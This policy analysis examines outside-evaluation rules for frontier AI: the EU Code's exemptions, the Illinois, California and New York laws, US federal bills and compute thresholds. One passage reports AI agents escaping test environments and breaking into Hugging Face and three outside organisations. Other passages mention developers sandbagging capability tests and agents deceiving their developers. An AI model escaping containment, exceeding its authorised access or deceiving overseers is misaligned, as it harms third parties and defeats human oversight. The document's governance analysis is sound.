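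This duty applies to the full assessment, which a provider completes before it places a model on the market and repeats after certain changes. Earlier in development, lighter tests are enough, and they do not require an outside evaluator. The provider decides when to run them, for instance when training reaches a certain amount of compute or when more employees get access. A company could therefore use an unreleased model internally as an agent for months before the Code required an outsider to examine it. This is a serious weakness, because an agent with internet access can do harm even if it has not been released.

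### The exemption for a "similarly safe or safer" model

A provider does not need an outside evaluator if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison is made separately for each risk, so a model could be exempt for biological weapons and not for cyberattacks. The reference model must meet these conditions:

- It came onto the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it went through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office received the report.
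- The provider knows enough about how it works, which the Code assumes for the provider's own models.
- No other good reason exists to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. Second, the model must score no higher on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from a negligible margin or a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk. Third, the provider must know of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. If the provider is uncertain, for example because of measurement errors, it should allow a wide margin.

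The exemption is sensible when a developer releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already examined, because evaluators are scarce and another four weeks of tests would reveal little. But a provider could use the exemption repeatedly while its models become much more capable in small steps. If each new model scores 1.5 percentage points higher than the last on a hacking test, the provider might call each increase minor, yet the score would rise by 15 points over ten releases. At one release every two months, that takes less than two years. The Code does not clearly stop a provider from using an exempt model as the reference for the next one. Comparing every new model with the last one that an outsider evaluated would fix this.

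A reference model from before July 2025 does not need to have had an outside evaluation either. This matters less every month for the best models, which are now far more capable than that generation, but it still helps providers of weaker models.

The wording also leaves a gap for agents, because the list of differences that can rule out the exemption covers capabilities, propensities and safeguards but not affordances. A provider could argue that a model given access to payment systems remains similarly safe because its benchmark scores have not changed. The better reading is that new access creates a materially different scenario, which would end the exemption, but a provider under time pressure may not read it that way.

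### The exemption for a failed search

The other exemption applies when a provider searches early but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days, and the provider must promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, the provider must take account of the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

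Without this exemption, a shortage of biologists who can test AI models could keep a sound model off the market. However, the provider also sets the terms of the call. It could offer a low fee, announce the work at a busy time or insist on a confidentiality agreement that no serious laboratory would sign, and then report truthfully that nobody suitable had accepted. The Code sets no minimum fee. It also lets the provider decide how much extra caution to take without the evaluation, which could be very little.

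The AI Office can question the explanation in the provider's report. It could do this more effectively if it kept a list of available evaluators, because a provider could then hardly claim that none existed. Under the Code, the AI Office offers help in finding evaluators only to small and medium-sized companies.

### What evaluators get, before and after release

Under the Code, outside evaluators should get the same kinds of resources as the provider's own testing teams. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal signals, its written reasoning (the "chain of thought"), and the version with the fewest safeguards, which shows what the model could do if someone got around them. Evaluators should also receive relevant information about training and past tests, enough computing power, and engineering support. The Code describes at least 20 business days for testing as appropriate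 for most risks and methods. Four weeks is a substantial part of a two-month release cycle, so providers have a reason to look for exemptions.

The tests should match the model's expected use, including the software and tools around it. If a provider knows that customers run its model as a payment agent, evaluating it only through a chat window would not be enough. The provider may not store or analyse what evaluators type or what the model answers without the evaluators' express permission, which makes it harder to train the model for the test.

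After release, Measure 3.5 requires the provider to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These evaluators can look for problems that nobody thought of before release. But free access doesn't fund their work, and the commitment doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine a particular risk. Models that count as similarly safe are also exempt from this requirement, so a provider that interprets the exemption too broadly can avoid outside evaluation both before and after release.

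### Changes that force a new assessment

Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a provider has to update its report, and repeat the full assessment as far as necessary, once it has good reason to think that its earlier justification no longer holds. The examples include:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances change materially, perhaps because of further training, new tools or more computing power for each task.
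- People use the model in materially different ways, or build it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one.
- Better tests show that the earlier assessment was probably wrong.

If the provider makes the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before customers get the changed model. Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model will arrive within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe.

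The Code comes closest to regulating deployments in its examples on tools and use. Suppose a developer sees that its model, once used mainly to draft emails, now makes payments for thousands of companies. That is a material change in use even though nobody has altered the model, and it can require a new assessment with outside evaluators. But the developer can react only to changes it notices. It would probably notice a sharp rise in calls to banking software, but not a change in one customer's safeguards.

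### How the requirement changed in drafting

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, called for sufficient independent expert testing before deployment, without specifying how much would be sufficient. The third draft, from March 2025, was firmer, committing providers to obtain outside assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before release, unless the model was similarly safe to another. The industry submission objected to this third draft.

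The final text of July 2025 kept the commitment but narrowed the task. Outsiders evaluate the model, but the provider does not have to let them review its whole risk assessment. An evaluator can find that the model succeeds in 45 per cent of simulated break-ins without reviewing whether the provider chose sensible tiers or left out an important risk.

The industry also wanted outside assessment to be required only where the provider lacked its own expertise, but the final rule on model evaluations contains no such condition. The security rules do contain a similar one, requiring outside reviews of a provider's defences only if its internal expertise is inadequate. The objection to the industry's proposal applies to this condition too.

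### A voluntary code behind a binding law

Signing the Code is voluntary. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes itself as a guide for demonstrating compliance with the Act, but says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it meets Article 55 by other adequate means, and could argue that thorough internal tests are enough. Outside evaluation is therefore closer to a strong default for providers that sign the Code than to an EU requirement.

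Most of the leading Western developers signed it in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluation. Meta refused to sign, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

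Under its power to evaluate models, the European Commission can also choose an outside evaluator itself. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf. The Commission can demand access to the model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it, including all the access that the provider's own staff have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the testers were doing. When it checks an expert's independence, it considers any contract with a provider in at least the previous twelve months.

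These evaluations avoid the main conflict of interest in Appendix 3.5, because the company under test does not pick the tester. But the Commission decides case by case whether to carry one out, and its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. Thirty-six people cannot examine every release from a dozen providers in depth, so the Commission will have to rely largely on evaluators that the providers choose.

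The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that these first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

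Two incidents from the summer of 2026 may show how far the AI Office's powers go. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business press report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

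Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they come onto the market. On that reading, the Act does not cover an agent that escapes during a test before release, regardless of which systems it breaks into. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that sources familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exclusion looks weaker for a new version of a model already on the market than for a model the company has never released, because the provider already has duties for the marketed model.

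By early December 2026, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, although officially it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it had also asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. The newsletter also describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, which argues that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. They have a point, because a provider reports its own compute, lists its own risks and judges for itself whether its model is similarly safe.

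### The companies that run the agents

All of these duties fall on model providers. A company that builds a payment agent on someone else's model does not have to look for systemic risks or hire an outside evaluator under Article 55 or the Code, even if the agent makes payments for half the supermarkets in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company would generally become a model provider only if it retrained the model using more than a third of the computation used for the original training. Changing the agent's instructions, tools or payment limits falls far below that threshold.

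Such a company has a right to report a suspected breach of its model provider's duties through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which is open to businesses that build systems on a general-purpose model. The channel could help the bill-paying company if its supplier hid a dangerous flaw, but it would not help a client who suspects the bill-paying company itself.

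The rules on high-risk systems apply to companies that build and use agents, but they rarely require outside evaluation. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, including recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, providers check their own systems for compliance under Article 43. An agent that serves as a safety component in an electricity grid can therefore go into service based on its provider's own assessment.

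Biometrics is the exception among the eight. The provider of a remote facial recognition system, for example, may check its own work if it has fully applied the official technical standards. If it has not, or if suitable standards do not exist, it must use a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, whether an outside body is necessary depends on the existing procedure for the product. A system that changes substantially needs a new assessment.

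From 2 December 2027, some deployers of high-risk systems will also have to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before using them. Uuk explains that they must send the results to the national supervisory authority. The authority can then check the results, but the deployer carries out the assessment itself. The bill-paying agent is probably not high-risk, so these requirements would not apply to it.

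*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the Act, concludes that a framework designed for conventional AI systems can be a poor fit for agents. It finds problems with how the Act divides monitoring and enforcement, its reliance on industry self-regulation, and the resources available to regulators. The payment agent shows how the division of duties can fail. The bill-paying company can remove its own safeguards after even a good outside evaluation of the model, and neither company then has to ask an outsider to examine the result.

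## American laws, bills and pledges that call for outside evaluators

Illinois has gone further than the EU by requiring the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The state Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would go further.

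### What the Illinois auditor checks

The duty falls on what the Illinois General Assembly calls a large frontier developer. This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $300 million in revenue that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would not need an auditor, but it would have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. A model counts even if the developer has never released it. Illinois is stricter here than the European Code, which does not require an outsider to examine a model used only internally.

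The developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. The statute sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and the developer can release a model without the auditor's approval. If the developer releases a new model every two months, each yearly audit will cover about six models that customers are already using.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, whose main duties are to:

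- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, including a summary of the risk assessments;
- send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from the developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to run 200 simulated break-ins before each release and to hold the model back if it succeeds in at least 60 per cent of them. The auditor finds the test records, a result of 55 per cent and the required vice-president's signature, so the developer has complied. The auditor does not have to check whether the engineers gave the model the tools a real hacker would use, or whether 60 per cent was a sensible limit.

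In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley describes the Act as a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work as intended. That would be an improvement, because a developer that skips its own tests in the rush before a release might be caught. The auditor examines a company's conduct, however, and may never examine an AI system. The statute therefore doesn't support the governor's office's claim, reported by MeriTalk, that Illinois is the first state to require regular safety audits of AI systems.

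An audit could still lead to a model being tested. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so if a developer promises outside tests of every model, the auditor can check that they took place. The ban on misleading statements may also lead to testing. If a developer announces that its model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, an auditor can hardly judge the claim without looking at test results, and might want new tests. But the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

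Making promises enforceable also gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to four weeks of outside testing but completes only three has broken its own framework, which is a violation. A developer that promises to involve third parties "where appropriate" runs much less risk of committing one. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of the previous year's revenue for any company that has to hire an auditor.

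The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The Act does not expressly mention access to the model, so an auditor who wanted to run new tests might have to argue for that access. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

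Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer decides what to redact, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must explain what kind of information it removed. Even if officials ask for the report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. This is a serious weakness, because the officials who could act on a bad finding may never see it.

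No auditor has yet worked under the Act. Its text sets out what developers will have to do, but nobody can tell from it how often audits will find problems that developers missed.

### California and New York require disclosure

California's SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, uses the same thresholds for large developers but does not require them to hire outside evaluators. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties in its framework. In its report on each new model, it must also state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it can lawfully report that none were.

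New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, contains almost the same two provisions. Accounts of the law differ because the bill changed before it passed. The original bill would have required large developers to retain auditors and send annual reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The replacement text that the New York State Senate (2026) took up in January has no such requirement.

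California legislators also dropped an audit requirement. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Illinois has allowed about eighteen months from the governor's signature, and its experience will show whether California's legislators were too cautious.

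Disclosure takes little effort and may have some effect, since a developer that used no outside evaluators has to say so publicly while its competitors list theirs. But a developer can comply with a vague sentence. Neither law requires it to say how long the evaluators worked, what access they had or whether they agreed with the developer's conclusions. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, correctly points out that New York's law leaves outside assessment almost entirely to developers' discretion, and argues that the state should make it compulsory.

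A bill that the New York State Senate (2026) sent to committee in May would add a yearly outside review to the RAISE Act. Like the Illinois auditor, the verifier would check whether a developer had followed its own framework. The bill improves on Illinois in several ways, though:

- The verifier would also report where the framework is too vague for anyone to judge compliance, which would make it harder to get by with empty promises.
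- It would check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements matched the findings.
- The verifier, and not the developer, would publish the summary.
- State officials could inspect the unredacted report.

From 2029, developers could hire only state-accredited verifiers. The state would also decide how much access verifiers get, so verifiers wouldn't have to negotiate it with each developer. A developer with a clear but weak framework could still pass.

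California may change its rules again. Engadget reported in December 2026 on a newly announced proposal there, the Assure Act.

### The bills in Congress

A bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with five co-sponsors, including Trahan. The bill's sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

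The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels of outside review for developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. The lower level would apply to developers that, over the past three years, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would need a yearly audit of compliance with their own framework, a requirement worded much like the one in the Illinois statute. Because the bill also counts spending, it would cover companies that have raised a lot of money but sold little. The start-up with $300 million in revenue that is exempt from the Illinois audit would need this one if it had spent $1 billion.

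Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to retain a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, both for models used internally and for released ones. This goes well beyond a compliance audit. In the example of the simulated break-ins, the IVO would have to consider whether the 60 per cent limit itself was too high.

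The bill treats safeguards as "adequate" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model with expected benefits of $20 billion could pass despite a 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $10 billion. Many people would reject that trade-off, particularly if the benefits went to the developer's customers and the losses to everyone else. The definition also requires the IVO to estimate a frontier model's benefits, and people who are good at testing whether a model can hack a hospital have no special skill at this.

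The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months. It would send each report to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer could not edit the government's copy first. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to give its opinion on whether the planned response is enough.

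Some events would lead to an extra report or assessment:

- The IVO learns something, for instance about a new capability, that makes it withdraw an earlier favourable finding. It must report within seven days.
- A critical safety incident occurs, or the developer substantially modifies a model. The Under Secretary may then order another assessment.
- The IVO concludes that a catastrophic risk is imminent. It must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend development or use of the model.

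A "substantial modification" here means a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature, that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Giving a model the ability to make payments might meet this definition, even if the developer doesn't retrain the model.

In Illinois, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July text has no such condition, so the Under Secretary could probably order a new assessment after an incident like the Hugging Face breach. The Illinois definition would probably not cover a break-in that injured nobody, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk.

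The July text contains two provisions that could weaken the scheme over time. It lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computation and money but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computation, those models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring them back. The text also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except those over wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might take the work, since one mistake could bankrupt them. But the protection also gives an IVO less reason to be careful, although it could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately controlled.

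By December 2026, Trahan had put forward a revised version. That month, the publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revision sets no binding federal safety standards and would not override stronger state laws. The July text had directed the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. Under the revision, the Illinois audit could continue alongside a federal system. The Illinois Act already allows developers to comply through a designated federal law if that law's audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent.

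Transformer described two competing proposals, neither of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This requirement would avoid the main weakness of a yearly audit, which can come months after a dangerous model reaches the public, but a slow regulator could delay a safe model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Government evaluators would not depend on the developer for fees, but the government would have to compete with AI companies to hire qualified people.

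### The White House accord

The quickest and least legally binding commitment is a voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

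According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have each committed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. By the same date, each company is to announce a timetable for technical safety controls and form an internal team to monitor model safety.

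The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. This order is odd because auditors need a standard to audit against, and each company could write its own after choosing its auditor. A company could also keep the pledge by signing a contract on 31 December for a narrow review that ends in 2028.

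Still, the accord could make later laws work better. If the auditors start early in 2027, they will have about a year of practice before Illinois requires audits, and their clients will have learned what records to keep.

### When the duty applies

The measures combine four kinds of trigger. Size determines which companies a rule covers, and the calendar, a release or an incident determines when those companies have to act.

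| Measure | Who has to act | When | What the outsider examines | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Every year from 2028 | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | Law |
| California SB 53 | Same thresholds as Illinois | At each release | No examination required; the developer discloses how far outsiders took part | Law |
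| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as Illinois | At each release | No examination required; the developer discloses how far outsiders took part | Law, in force from January 2027 |
| New York bill of May 2026 | Same thresholds as Illinois | Every year | Compliance with the framework; redactions; public statements | Bill in committee |
| FRONTIER Act, July text: audit | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Every year | Compliance with the framework | Bill, since revised |
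| FRONTIER Act, July text: IVO | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | At least every six months; also after some incidents and changes | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Bill, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Before release | Whether the model should get approval | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | AI developers | Mostly from 18 months after enactment | The developer's work, through government evaluators inside the company | Discussion draft |
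| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Hire by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing | Not specified in the deadlines | Voluntary pledge |

A size threshold is easy for developers to apply, but size is only a proxy for danger, since passing $500 million in revenue does not itself make a developer riskier. Every year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions and consider whether outsiders could verify that a company meets them.

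A fixed audit date lets evaluators plan their staffing and makes a missed audit obvious, but it isn't tied to what the company is doing. A developer might release its most dangerous model in February and hire its auditor in December. A rule based on release ensures that models are examined while harm can still be prevented, but it delays each model and gives developers a reason to call a new model a minor update. It also misses models that a developer uses only internally.

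An incident is the best evidence that an earlier assessment was wrong, so reopening the assessment afterward makes sense. But incidents would be a poor choice as the only trigger for catastrophic risks, because the first incident could be the catastrophe. This trigger also depends on companies noticing and reporting incidents.

A sensible law would select developers by size, require tests before a major release, and reopen the assessment after an incident or a large change. The yearly audit would then check that the developer had done all this. The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains most of these elements but does not require an IVO's approval for release.

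### Companies that only run agents

None of the three state laws requires a company to hire an evaluator simply for running AI agents. A bank with $50 billion in revenue could let 100,000 agents move its customers' money and not be covered by any of them, as long as it had not trained a frontier model. The federal bills and the accord also focus on developers. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted that a federal draft circulating in June left most AI deployers outside its direct scope.

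California and New York count a company that retrains someone else's frontier model as a frontier developer only if the company has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. The Illinois definition is less explicit about whose computation counts, so a large company that retrains an open model might want legal advice. As in the EU, changing only an agent's tools or safeguards would not bring a company under the rules for developers.

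The emergency power in the July text of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to regulating a deployment. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a frontier model for particular uses or users, and so could stop a developer from supplying it for payment agents. But the Secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill does not require the companies that run the agents to look for one.

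The bill-paying company might learn from the published summary of its supplier's audit that the supplier had skipped some tests, but not that its own payment limit was missing. To cover such a company, legislators would need a trigger based on the deployment, such as how much money the company's agents can move in a day without human approval.

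## Data on models and deployed agents: do the thresholds find the risk?

A compute threshold is a good trigger only if models above it are much more likely to be dangerous than models below it. They probably were when legislators chose 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, but the difference shrinks each year as training methods improve. Training compute is also a poor indicator of how a company uses an agent, so even a well-chosen threshold can miss a dangerous deployment.

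### Estimating compute and counting models

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token adds up two steps of training. To predict a token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more operations for each. The earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens required 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU threshold. The same model would cross the threshold if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens.

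The rule applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of them at a time. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of what a dense model of that size would need.

Developers know how much computation they used to train a model, but outsiders often have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, and 22 more that it cannot rule out. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For eight of the models it gives no figure and relies on clues such as performance and the developer's resources.

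When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores. For models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One Llama 3 model was trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, but the method estimated 2.0 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵. A regulator could seldom use this method to prove that a developer had failed to declare a model.

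The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the true number must now be higher. Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above the American threshold of 10²⁶. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research organisation GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Both projections are extrapolations, and GovAI's wide range shows how uncertain they are.

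A few companies may build most of these models, so the number of regulated companies might not grow as fast as the number of models. But each model could need its own evaluation. If 50 new models a year each needed five evaluators for 20 working days on each of the Code's four compulsory risks, the evaluations would take 20,000 working days a year, or about 90 people working full time. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI have only a few hundred full-time employees in total, so evaluating harmless models would occupy a large share of them.

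### How well compute predicts danger

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates a model's capability to its compute with a simple equation:

C = k log F + b

C is the model's capability, estimated from its benchmark results, and F is its training compute. The constant k measures how much capability a developer gains by using more compute with the same training recipe, and b measures how good the recipe is. The researchers estimate k from families of models that share a recipe, then track how b changes over time.

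Compute is therefore a fairly good guide to capability within a model family, but a poorer one between families, because training methods keep improving. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. A capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026, well below the EU threshold.

A fixed threshold would then increasingly cover models far behind the best and miss new ones as capable as those that first worried legislators. No single number would solve both problems, because raising the threshold would spare some harmless models from evaluation but miss more of the dangerous ones, and lowering it would do the opposite.

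General capability is also different from dangerous capability. Epoch AI's list includes three video generators (Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3), which would be little help in breaking into a hospital network. Epoch AI also looked for biology models above 10²⁵ operations and found none. A specialised model that helped someone design a dangerous virus could therefore be far below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

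### Three ways to do more with less compute

**Better algorithms.** *Small models, big threats* (2026) analysed more than 5,000 models on Hugging Face and found that the size needed for competitive benchmark scores had fallen by up to ten times in a year. This is strong evidence that capable models are getting smaller, but weaker evidence that they need less training compute, because a developer who cuts the parameters to a tenth and trains on ten times as much data uses the same compute. The researchers also simulated the computing power needed for various harmful campaigns and found that many could run on consumer hardware, though this doesn't show that the campaigns would succeed.

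In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens of training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this takes 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on that text takes another 2.1 × 10²⁴. Even if a regulator counts both, the total is 6.1 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold. Yet the small model benefits from the large one, which took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

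**Computing power after training.** A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or tries a task many times. If an agent succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts at a break-in, and each attempt is independent, 100 attempts give it an 87 per cent chance of at least one success, with no change in its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing compute thresholds and found that none imposes obligations based on the compute used to run a model. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on running models with more compute and three other ways to reach frontier capability below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a trained model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training.

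*The Closing Window* (2026) identifies two conditions for training thresholds to work: advanced models must need large, monitored computing clusters, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. The techniques above make the second condition less likely to hold. Distributed training, which spreads the work over many small clusters, could do the same to the first. A developer could use it to build a large model without using any site that a government monitors. This matters more for developers who want to hide than for established companies that declare their compute.

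*Beyond Training* concludes that compute thresholds are still useful as a first screen, and this seems right. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model or count its users. A regulator could use compute to decide which models to look at first, but should not treat a model below the threshold as safe.

### Testing what a model can do

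An alternative is to measure capability directly. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier if its performance on a broad suite of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. This definition would include an efficient model that used little compute and exclude an old model that used a lot.

However, the cut-off depends on how fast the best models improve. If the best score rises from 40 to 80 in a year, every model above 40 counts as frontier. If it rises only from 78 to 80, a model that scores 75 does not count, although it may be just as dangerous in either case. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this. They also accept that the definition misses systems with poor general scores but dangerous specialised abilities, and suggest separate thresholds for particular risks.

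For agents, the length of task a model can complete is probably more informative than its score on exam questions. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures how long a task, in human working time, agents can complete with 50 per cent reliability. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) reports that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year, so if the best agent could handle ten-hour tasks, the one-year rule would cover agents that can handle tasks of about three hours. But long tasks are not necessarily dangerous, so the measure would also pick out a model that is only good at harmless work, such as cleaning up the code of accounting software.

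Capability tests have two practical weaknesses as triggers. Nobody can run them before the model exists, and a developer has a reason to do badly if a high score brings extra duties. It can lower its score by choosing weak prompts or withholding useful tools, whereas it can't easily hide the size of a training run from its own engineers.

### The dual trigger

Vanschoren's study, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published as an outside expert's view, proposes a dual trigger under which a regulator would consider both a model's general capabilities and its harmful tendencies, as measured by safety benchmarks. Vanschoren argues that a very capable model need not be dangerous, while a less capable one may be unusually likely to help with an attack or unusually good at it.

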